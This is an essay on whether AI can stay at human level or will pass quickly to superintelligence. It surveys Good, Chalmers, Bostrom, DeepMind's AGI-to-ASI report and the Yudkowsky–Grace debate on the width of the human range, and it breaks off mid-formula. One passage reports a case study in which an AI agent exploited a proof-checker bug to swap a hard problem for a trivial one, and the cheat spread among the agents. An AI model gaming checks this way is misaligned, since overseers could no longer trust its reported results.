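# Can AI Stay at Human Level? The Claim That Nothing Stable Lies Between Today's AI and Superintelligence

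## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a computer system about as capable as a median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts on virtually all cognitive tasks. Some AI forecasters argue that human-level AI cannot last because machines that match people will soon far surpass them, so nothing stable lies between present systems and superintelligence. Others expect progress to level off near human ability, to continue so slowly that societies live with human-level machines for decades, or to stop where people decide that it should. The two sides disagree about how long the interval between the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence will be.

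### Four meanings of "stable"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "stable", which covers at least four propositions.

- Existence: someone can build a system that is human-level and no more.
- Plateau: the best AI systems stop improving near human level, although developers keep trying to improve them.
- Persistence: a finished system keeps the level it had when its developer released it.
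- Restraint: people can keep AI at human level by choice, even if they know how to go further.

Any of these can be true while the other three are false. If a laboratory builds a machine that does everything about as well as an average office worker, Existence is true. But the next year's model may still be far better, customers may make the old one more capable by adding new tools, and governments may be unable to stop either.

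Or suppose that AI progress stops for good because data or electricity runs out. Capabilities would plateau, but the systems might write software better than any programmer and still fail at simple errands, in which case no system would ever have been merely human-level. Nobody would have chosen the plateau, and owners could still make individual systems more or less capable within that limit.

Persistence can also be true on its own. If new tools and further tuning made little difference to a trained system, every model would stay at the same level after training, even as each new generation was more capable than the last. Finally, Restraint is the ability to cap AI, which governments might have but decide not to use. If they did impose a cap, most of the work might be policing systems that would otherwise gradually become more capable, and those systems might have very uneven abilities.

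People who call human-level AI unstable usually mean to deny plateau and restraint, but they can easily end up denying the other two as well. Rapid progress at the frontier is poor evidence that an old model will change. The fact that a stored model never changes is also weak evidence that AI as a whole will stop advancing.

### Where the argument comes from

The statistician I. J. Good set out the reasoning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the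 last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Recursive self-improvement is now the usual name for this loop, in which AI contributes to the research that produces better AI, which then contributes more.

Good started with a machine already far above the cleverest human. His argument does not cover how long AI would take to get there from the level of a median person. The phrase "better machines" also leaves a gap. By definition, the machine is a better designer than people are, but an explosion requires it to design machines better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) filled this gap in *The Singularity*. If people designed the machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design, so a designer superior to people can design a better one. The definition does not establish how much better the new machine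 would be or how many times the process could repeat.

*All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, reproduces Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century. None did, but his argument is conditional, so the missed date counts against his timing without affecting the inference.

Chalmers divided the route to superintelligence into three stages. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades, which was cautious, since he thought "within years" was not unreasonable. Because each of the later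 steps could take decades, his conclusion would still be true if human-level AI remained the most advanced AI for much of a working lifetime.

Chalmers called the step from AI to AI+ the extension premise. Whether it holds depends on how the first human-level AI is made. An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because doing it better does not produce exceptionally intelligent children. Emulating a brain in software has the same limitation, because beyond some point a more faithful emulation is no more intelligent. Machine learning seems extendible, since developers who get a human-level system out of a learning algorithm can improve the algorithm or extend the learning. An opponent of the premise has to hold that human intelligence is at or near a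 maximum, or that the human ability to create intelligence happens to stop at exactly the human level. Chalmers saw little prior reason to believe either idea, but he did not refute them.

The step from AI+ to AI++, the amplification premise, is a precise version of Good's argument. Each system creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed ratio, and enough of these steps add up to superintelligence. The premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If measured intelligence rises by 10 per cent each generation, it grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But Chalmers also described how the thesis could fail, with a 10 per cent gain yielding only 5 per cent at the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Self-improvement could then continue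 forever while intelligence levelled off about 21 per cent above where it began.

Chalmers called the ways in which the thesis could fail structural obstacles, and they make up the case for a plateau. A correlation obstacle would arise if, for example, a machine kept getting better at programming without getting better at science or at making peace. Its abilities would then be very uneven, which bears on the question of existence. He reserved "defeaters" for whatever prevents people or machines from using a capacity they have, whether disasters, disinclination or active prevention. Defeaters include restraint, and Chalmers thought that motives were the most likely to block an explosion. He was less sure that prevention could last. When he raised the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, their consensus was that the American government would not try to block such research, because a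 foreign power would then be more likely to succeed first.

He added that the recursion need not start at human level, a complication that later writers often leave out. A system well below people overall could start it if it were good enough at improving itself or designing successors, and AI might then pass through the human level on its way up.

The best-known version of the claim comes from Bostrom (2014). *Superintelligence* compares progress to a railway on which superhuman intelligence is the next stop, a short distance after human level: "The train might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station." Later in the book, Bostrom supports this by treating the speed of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of making progress. He expects effort to rise once machines reach human level, because people will invest much more and the machines will take over more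 of the work.

*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to that chapter, summarises the three speeds Bostrom distinguished. A slow takeoff from human level to superintelligence takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not exclude a slow one. These labels are not standard, so it is safer to give the length of time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days and slow if it takes years or decades. They would therefore call a three-year takeoff slow, while Bostrom would call it moderate.

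The reading-group guide's writer did not find the case for speed convincing. The disputed step is the crossover, the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. Google's staff use Google's search engine, so in a weak sense Google already improves itself. But if they spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours on searches, a search engine that is 10 per cent faster saves only 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement arrives imperceptibly sooner. Feedback becomes powerful only when a project supplies most of its own inputs. Nobody has measured how far beyond human level that happens, and Bostrom's chapter gives no estimate, so the idea of AI "swooshing by" human level is a guess.

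### Where the two lines fall

The length of the interval depends on where it starts and ends, and writers place both points very differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, a group the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It must also do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The report limits the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited technology could in principle match a superintelligence at anything by building one first.

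There is a wide gap between the thresholds for AGI and ASI. A system that performs at expert level in every field, but not above it, falls in that gap. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this case and remark that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, but they don't name it because they don't need finer distinctions. The gap makes up much of the middle ground whose stability is in question.

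Other definitions narrow this range. Bostrom's definition, quoted in the notes of the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, requires a superintelligence to greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, but not to outperform a corporation. At the lower end, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI primarily as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. If that work is skilled, this is a later milestone than matching the median person on most tasks.

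Suppose, for example, that AI matches the median person in year 0, matches a good practitioner in every profession in year 3, beats the best individual in every field in year 4, and beats large expert organisations in year 10.

| Human level begins at | Superintelligence = beats the best individual | Superintelligence = beats large expert organisations |
|---|---|---|
| The median person | 4 years | 10 years |
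| A good practitioner in every profession | 1 year | 7 years |

One forecaster could say these events show AI reaching superintelligence within a year, and another could say they show a decade at intermediate levels, without the two disagreeing about any facts. An even stricter starting point can eliminate the interval. If human-level AI means a machine that outperforms humans at every task, it already surpasses the best individual human when it arrives.

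Real forecasts vary just as much. Sarma and colleagues cite a large expert survey whose 2023 median for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap reflects a real difference between the milestones, because full automation also requires firms to put the machines to work. Even when the definition stayed the same, the framing of the question shifted answers by ten to fifteen years. These forecasts are for arrival dates rather than the interval itself, but an interval is the difference between two such dates, so estimates of it also depend on how both are defined and framed.

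### What would count as evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Sarma and colleagues report that the best systems often score close to the maximum on a leading benchmark within two years of its release, and that test material turns up in training data. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. It has no maximum in principle, although testers have to keep finding longer tasks.

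Training compute is the computing power developers use once, to make a system. Inference compute is the computing power used each time someone runs the system, and with more of it, the system can work on a problem for longer. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They estimate that each year hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. They round down the product, which is 11.25. They stress that every factor is uncertain, and they cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency alone grows sixfold a year.

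Ten years of growth at that rate is a factor of ten billion. In principle, that is enough to replace each copy of a present-day system running now with more copies than there are people. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. Each copy could therefore stay at human level permanently while the copies together outperformed any human organisation. Anyone who predicts a plateau has to specify whether the limit applies to one copy or to all of them together.

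A single system that scored within the ordinary human range on nearly every cognitive task would show that human-level AI can exist. Evidence against this would be a series of systems that reach the human median on their weakest skills only after surpassing the best humans on many others. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to fit this pattern, because current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. If they are right, "merely human-level" can at best describe a system's overall usefulness, with large strengths offsetting large weaknesses.

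The strongest evidence for a plateau would be scores that stay flat for years on unsaturated tests while effective compute keeps growing and developers keep trying to improve their systems. Flat scores on a saturated benchmark would not count, and flat scores during a chip shortage or an agreed pause could be explained by the shortage or the pause. A stall may also be temporary. Bostrom recounts two "AI winters", periods of falling funds and interest that began in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, and progress resumed after both. Continued gains well beyond expert level would refute a plateau near human ability. Other signs could appear earlier. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI completes multiweek software projects on its own, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Neither would prove that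 AI will go past human level, but the second would show that Good's loop had begun to close.

A stored program trivially persists, because it does not age and anyone can copy it exactly. A useful test of persistence therefore keeps the trained system fixed and changes its surroundings. Testers would take a model released some years ago, give it the tools and inference compute that users have now, and repeat the original tests. An unchanged score would support persistence. A higher score would show drift, which is a change in what an already trained system can do. A lower score after careless tuning would also show drift.

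Restraint is the hardest of the four to observe, because an unused ability leaves no trace. The best evidence would be developers who clearly could build a more capable system but refrained for years, while their rivals did the same and outsiders could verify it. A delay by one company is weak evidence if its competitors continue. A limit that governments adopt and then drop under pressure, or that someone secretly evades, would count against restraint. So would a limit that holds only while advanced AI is expensive. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

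## Whether any AI is ever merely human-level

There may never be an AI that is merely human-level. A machine's skills improve at different rates, and its owner can run a million copies of the same program at ten times human speed, which nobody can do with a person. If these two points are decisive, AI will go directly from falling short of people to surpassing them.

### Uneven skills

Grace (2015) argued in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that if an AI's abilities develop independently and at different rates, many will be far past human level by the time it has the full human set. She noted that a "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been much better than people at arithmetic. A mix of abilities far above human level in some skills and below it in others is usually called a jagged profile. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Anthony Aguirre defines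 "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above top expert level, so a full AGI is superhuman from the start.

How much this implies depends on what "human-level" means for a machine with such a profile. A hypothetical AI has five skills, scored on a scale where the median person gets 100 and the best living person gets 180. Each skill improves by a fixed number of points a year.

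| Skill | Gain per year | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 20 | 200 | 220 | 380 |
| Writing | 10 | 110 | 120 | 200 |
| Programming | 20 | 70 | 90 | 250 |
| Understanding everyday scenes | 10 | 40 | 50 | 130 |
| Running long projects unsupervised | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Average | 14 | 86 | 100 | 212 |

A forecaster who averages the skills will say that this AI reaches human level in year 1, when it scores 20 on long projects and couldn't be left to do one unsupervised. Genewein and colleagues define human level as reaching the median on most tasks. By that standard, the AI gets there halfway through the second year if "most" means three skills out of five, and in year 6 if it means four. A forecaster who requires even the weakest skill to reach human level will say year 9, and by then the AI has passed the best living person at recall, writing and programming.

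The date also depends on which skills are counted. If recall is left out, the average reaches 100 after about 3.4 years instead of one. *The shape of AGI*, an online essay, similarly warns about averages, saying that a model at "50% human performance" would probably be better than humans at some skills and much worse at others, and that making it larger would improve those skills unequally.

Grace is right that the year-9 machine would not simply match an ordinary person, but it would not be superintelligent either. Its understanding of everyday scenes reaches 180 only in year 14, and its handling of long projects only in year 17. For the eight years from year 9 to year 17, the machine is at least as good as the median person at everything but not yet better than the best person at everything. So a jagged profile rules out an even match with people, but it does not by itself make the interval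 short. The interval's length depends on how long the slowest skill takes to cross the human range.

### Ranking minds on one line

The five-skill example assumes that very different abilities can be put on a common scale and weighed against one another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, say that any way of doing this is arbitrary. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no privileged way to sort them, so any overall score depends on the weights its author chooses. A system might score 3.56 under one model and very differently under another that is about as plausible.

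Genewein and colleagues do think in terms of a single line, though loosely. Their background measure is the Legg–Hutter score, which adds up an agent's performance over every computable task:

score = Σ 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the agent's expected reward on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Nobody can compute the score exactly. Weighting tasks by simplicity is also a choice, and the weights don't depend on what people want done. Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the score literally, and they accept that two agents with similar scores can have very different abilities.

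Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to a climb. Everyone who reaches a summit passes the three-quarter mark, though not by the same path. If intelligence were a single quantity, AI would have to pass through human level in that limited sense. But they think intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that sometimes combines superhuman insight with surprising errors in the same field, and they do not expect it to pass through a phase when it is humanlike overall. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls today's chatbots "savant systems" and says developers would have to dumb down some of the chatbots' skills to make them match a normal human. She warns that anyone who waits for AI to behave just like a person before worrying about superintelligence could be caught off guard.

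This supports the argument that no AI is ever merely human-level, but it weakens the wider claim that nothing stable lies between present systems and superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think people will probably keep some strengths that machines lack, so a brilliant but uneven system is much more likely than one that beats people at virtually everything. In that case AI might remain between today's level and superintelligence indefinitely, though "human-level" would describe it poorly.

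Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw part of their evidence from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that no person notices. Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the data that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. The experiments are good evidence that machines make different mistakes from people, but weaker evidence that machines will always make them, because developers can look for failures and train against them.

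The technology writer Kevin Kelly went further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), published on his blog, The Technium, arguing that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, he argued, and a squirrel that remembers where it put several thousand acorns is better at that than any person. He also argued that designers cannot optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialised ones. In his view, no single machine will do everything better than people do, just as two centuries of industry have not produced one machine that beats an average person at every physical task.

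*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts most of Kelly's premises but rejects this conclusion. Playing centre field in baseball takes several distinct skills, but every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than the blog's author because he is better at each of those skills. In mathematical terms, minds form a partial order, in which one mind ranks above another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. If each is better than the other at something, neither ranks higher.

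Kelly's criticism doesn't undermine the concept of superintelligence, because a system that outperforms people at virtually everything ranks above them on any weighting of abilities that doesn't put much weight on the exceptions. It is a bigger problem for "merely human-level", because a jagged system, better than a person at some tasks and worse at others, is neither above, below nor level with that person unless someone specifies how much each ability counts. Kelly's engineering argument also overlooks that a general machine only has to beat people, not specialised machines, to surpass people, and that it can use a calculator or a chess program when it needs one.

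### The claim that human-level AI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, think human-level AI already exists. Their comment in the journal Nature was out by 3 February 2026, when the philosophy blog Leiter Reports drew attention to it in a post titled *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* They sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego. A system at the Turing-test tier has basic literacy and holds an adequate conversation. At the expert tier, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about practical and creative matters. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries.

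Chen and his co-authors hold that the leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to demand the third, since few people reach it. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Chen thinks sceptics confuse general intelligence with superintelligence, because they expect a machine to know everything when no individual does. He and his colleagues concede, in passages that appear in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that any exact threshold is arbitrary. But people don't need one to recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it despite being superhuman at sums.

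In the comments under the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out that the four authors start from a definition based on human abilities (a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can) and then dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred bias. They also set aside autonomy, likening a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, who answered only when someone asked. Each exclusion makes the date of human-level AI earlier. In the five-skill example, dropping long unsupervised projects moves the weakest-skill date from year 9 to year 6.

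Tim Maudlin objected that good answers do not prove intelligence, since a large enough look-up table of replies could pass any typed test. He may be right about what intelligence is, but the claim that AI cannot stay at human level concerns what AI systems can do. A machine that does a scientist's work has the same effect on science whether or not it understands anything.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus raise the more practical objection that success on tests does not establish the robust, flexible competence that the term AGI originally meant. In one comparison, language models often matched people's verdicts on the reliability of news sources but reached them differently. People withheld judgement when evidence was thin, while the models tended to be confident even when the material they were given flagged the uncertainty.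 Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that current models struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work.

The complaint about long tasks is now weaker. Genewein and colleagues, writing later in 2026, cite a case in which AI was used to translate a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Yet they also think current models fall short of AGI. The three groups agree on much of what current models can do, and much of their disagreement is about which skills count and whether one weak skill disqualifies a system.

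Money can depend on whether an AI counts as human-level. When Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership in October 2025, they agreed that Microsoft would keep first use of OpenAI's technology in products until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI and a panel of experts verified the declaration. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports these terms and says a visitor from 1995 would probably call current systems humanlike. People keep raising the standard after machines meet it, as they did with chess.

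If Chen and his co-authors are right, human-level AI has existed since at least February 2026, yet as of October no system has met DeepMind's standard for superintelligence. By their dating, then, AI did not jump from human level to superintelligence within days. The best systems kept improving over those eight months, so the delay is not evidence of a plateau.

### What an owner can do with a program

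Even an AI that matched a person skill for skill would differ from a person in what its owner could do with it. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, and all of them grow with computing power:

- *Input and output speed.* Today's language models take in several books in seconds.
- *Processing speed.* More computing power lets a system take its steps faster or follow many lines of thought in parallel.
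- *Memory.* A system can hold far more in mind at once than a person can, and current models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
- *Independence from the hardware.* An owner can move an AI to a better computer, possibly while it is running.
- *Exact copying.* A copy includes everything the original has learned, and the owner can start, pause or restore it at will.
- *Shared learning.* One copy can train on another's records, and identical copies can even pool the adjustments that training makes to each of them.

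Speed and memory make each copy of an AI more capable, so one that reasoned no better than a median person would still have read more than any scholar. Copying an AI doesn't improve its reasoning, but it adds workers without the twenty-odd years a society needs to raise and educate a person.

Genewein and colleagues qualify the list. They note that a record of someone else's experience is not always enough to learn how to act, and that giving today's models more time to think soon stops helping. They also cite the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that people have to form deep, abstract models of the world because they communicate slowly. In his view, machines with fast connections may never need to form such models and so may not learn how.

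### A million copies against a research field

DeepMind's standard for superintelligence is based on what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years. In that time, 30,000 experts would do 300,000 person-years of work. One million copies of a human-level AI, each running at ten times human speed, would do 10 million person-years of work in a single year. They would finish the experts' 300,000 in eleven days, or sooner if we also count the nights and weekends they could work through.

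The eleven-day figure is not credible, partly because some work cannot be divided. If every step needs the result of the one before, extra copies don't help and only speed does. In the extreme case, the experts' ten years of work are a single chain of such steps, and the AI needs a year however many copies there are. That is still ten times as fast as the experts, which is about the speed Genewein and colleagues expect of a superintelligence.

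Waiting for experiments slows the copies more, because faster thinking doesn't make cells grow or chemicals react any faster. Suppose the experts spend a share w of their ten years waiting, and neither speed nor numbers can shorten the wait. The copies then need 10w years for waiting and 1 − w years for thinking, or 1 + 9w years in total. If the experts spend a tenth of their time waiting, the copies take 1.9 years. If the experts spend half their time waiting, the copies take 5.5 years, which is faster than the experts but far short of a tenfold speedup. Better hypotheses could reduce the number of experiments, and experiments that run entirely on computers cause less delay.

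The copies are also median performers, and the arithmetic is weakest when it compares them with experts. If ten years of median work equal one year of expert work, the million copies still supply a million expert-years annually. Even if it took about 33 years of median work to equal one expert-year, the copies would match the experts' whole decade of work in one year. But on some tasks, no amount of median work can replace expert work, because a million people who can't take the decisive step individually may not be able to take it together either. Coming up with general relativity may be one such task. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed asking whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could do it.

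The AI's jagged profile makes this objection less serious where the AI is strong, since a "median" system may well be an expert programmer with an expert's knowledge of the literature. But every copy has the same weaknesses, which makes the objection more serious in those areas. If every copy loses its way in long projects, an organisation staffed only by copies may do so too.

The difficulty of coordination also limits what groups of AI agents can achieve. Human organisations gain from dividing tasks among people with different talents, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far near-identical copies can do the same. At present, groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel. Working in groups can also cause failures. In a case study by Paglieri and colleagues, agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug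 in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents denounced the cheating and organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop it. AI organisations do have one advantage over human firms, which is that they need fewer layers of hierarchy if a manager can talk to every worker at once.

Rough estimates of these losses do not defeat the argument. If ten median years count as one expert year, and poor coordination and duplicated effort waste four-fifths of what remains, the copies still deliver 200,000 expert-years annually. They would match the experts' decade in a year and a half, provided the work can be divided among them and is not held up by laboratory work. These discounts are guesses, and no experiment has yet tested a group of AI agents at anything near this scale.

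A developer would not have a million copies of a human-level AI running at ten times human speed on the first day. If it could run 1,000 copies at human speed, it would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to get there, assuming that running one copy ten times as fast takes no more compute than running ten copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, so this would take four years. They also cite MacAskill and Moorhouse, who estimate that the AI "population" grows about 25-fold a year. At that rate, it would take a little under three years.

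The argument that no AI is ever merely human-level therefore fails in its simplest form. A system can be at least as good as the median person at everything and still be far below superintelligence, and Genewein and colleagues accept that running more copies does not make any one of them more intelligent. But they also find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to the step from AGI to ASI, so a version of the argument based on numbers survives. On work that divides well, many copies may have the same effects as one smarter system within a few years of the first copy, even if no copy becomes more capable.

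## How wide the human range is and how long AI takes to cross it

An AI that matches the median person at every task must still surpass the best person at each one before it comes near the standard for superintelligence. The gap between the median and the best is part of the human range, which runs from a beginner's performance on a task to that of the best living person. If this range is narrow, AI will be at human level only briefly, but if it is wide, crossing it could take years or decades even if progress never slows.

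### The village idiot and Einstein

In a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known argument that the human range is narrow. He argued that people picture a scale of intelligence running from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they deal socially only with other people. He drew a longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a long empty stretch to the right. He pointed out that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences, and that either of them differs far more from a chimpanzee. He also thought there was plenty of room above Einstein, because evolution shaped the brain for hunting and arguing over meat rather than for physics.

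Yudkowsky gave no crossing time in the essay, but his argument suggests a short one. If the effort of building a mind depends on how much brain designs differ, then developers who have spent decades getting from mouse to village idiot should need very little more to reach Einstein. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made this point in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He wrote that, for all anyone knows, AI could reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky himself predicted a sudden jump in AI capability that would take weeks or hours.

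The argument is weakest when it infers from the similarity of human brains that AI can cross the human range with little effort. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and likely pace of AI, collected evidence that very similar people perform very differently. Runners' bodies have almost the same design, yet the fastest people run 100 metres twice as fast as mediocre runners and a mile four times as fast, according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one year's Putnam competition, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. The last two comparisons leave out people who never became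 scientists or entered the contest, so the full range is probably wider. All three comparisons reflect training and motivation as well as ability.

AI Impacts cautioned that although breaking a random part of a machine will often make it worse, this does not mean that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part will make it better. A brain-dead person has much the same brain architecture as a healthy one, but nobody concludes that an AI at the level of the brain-dead person is nearly at the level of the healthy one. So the similarity of human brains is poor evidence that AI will cross the human range quickly, and large differences between people are equally poor evidence that it will cross slowly.

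Humans are individually cleverer than chimpanzees, but they also inherit knowledge from earlier generations. *New report*, a post outlining Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, lists how much each of these contributes to the gap between the two species as one of the paper's questions. The more of the gap inherited knowledge explains, the less we can learn from it about brain design, and the less reason we have to think that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is trivial by comparison.

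### Why the range might be wide

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, then Grace's data on game-playing programs, so he looked for an explanation that would reconcile them.

Grace's own explanation was mutational load. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, natural selection removes them slowly, and people carry different numbers of them. As a result, some brains work better than others even though they share the same design. Alexander accepted that this explains why people differ, but objected that it does not solve the puzzle, because the difference between a mouse and an average person still looks immeasurably larger than that between an average person and Einstein.

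Perhaps brains have no suitable hardware for chess. A brain does complex calculations to catch a ball, yet most people cannot multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander imagined a child with a $5,000 gaming computer that runs only Minecraft, who has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. If chess is like that, bad players are close to the worst play possible, and good players have found a way to use more of their brain's computing power. The human range would then be wide in chess and narrow in tasks brains evolved to do. Driving counted against this explanation, because it depends on recognising objects and moving among them, which brains evolved to do. Yet when Alexander was writing in 2017, self-driving cars seemed to have stalled somewhere between bad drivers and good ones.

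Alexander also considered uneven skills. Self-driving cars had faster reflexes than any driver and never got lost, but they coped badly with ice and with animals in the road, so they may have been "human-level" only on average. He was puzzled that such averages should fall inside the human range so often. A reader called alexsloat replied in the comments that people only compare themselves with computers on tasks where both have a chance, so nobody holds a contest at compiling spreadsheets. That seems right, and it means the tasks with a good historical record are not a fair sample of tasks in general.

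Alexander's remaining explanation drops Yudkowsky's picture and assumes that the human range is wide. Suppose that on a scale of animal intelligence a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's 20 would, at the same pace, need another 45 to reach Einstein. Alexander had only weak evidence for such a scale. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread not much smaller than the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's 275 to 500. He also saw an unwelcome implication. If evolution covered such a vast distance in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design works, as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge, and AI could then cross even a wide human range quickly.

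### Whether language models refuted Yudkowsky

Language models revived the argument. Chatbots have been able to hold a conversation and write a passable essay for several years. Critics say AI thus reached roughly the level of a dull person and then stayed in the human range for years, which Yudkowsky's picture ruled out. In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed on X that he had underestimated the distance, partly, he said, out of youthful idealism. Some sympathetic readers suggested that he had conceded too much, because the drawing was only about how much intelligence is possible above Einstein's level. He did not accept this defense and confirmed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein.

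Yudkowsky's remaining defence was that the crossing had so far taken less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the level of the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. Seven per cent is a little over five years. That is short compared with the history of computing, and Yudkowsky can fairly claim that Hanson's side expected nothing so quick. But the dispute about human-level AI is over whether people get days or years to react, and by that measure five years is a large correction.

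Others on his side say that language models were never a fair test of how fast AI can cross the human range. A model learns first by imitating human writing. The internet has a huge amount of ordinary writing and very little by geniuses, so training quickly lifts a model to an ordinary level, and further progress depends on data that are hard to get. Some also suggest that the models make up for mediocre reasoning with vast knowledge, and that adding knowledge raises performance more slowly than adding intelligence would. On either view, the slow crossing is particular to this one method, and a machine that thought more like people do might still cross the range in days.

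If imitation explained everything, progress should have slowed markedly once models had absorbed what ordinary text could teach them. But the length of software task that models can complete has kept growing at least as fast as before. Someone who defends the forecast of a fast crossing by saying that present systems don't count, because they are not yet generally intelligent, also rules out the evidence that could confirm it, along with the evidence against it.

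### How to time a crossing

Crossing time is how long AI takes to go from beginner level to beating the best person at a given task. To measure it, a researcher determines the scores of a beginner, a median performer, an expert and the best living person, finds the date when a system first passed each score, and calculates the time between those dates.

Using dates avoids a problem with scales that the argument about village idiots never escapes. Chess ratings show it well. The Elo system turns the gap between two players' ratings into odds. If the gap is D points, then

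odds = 10^(D/400)

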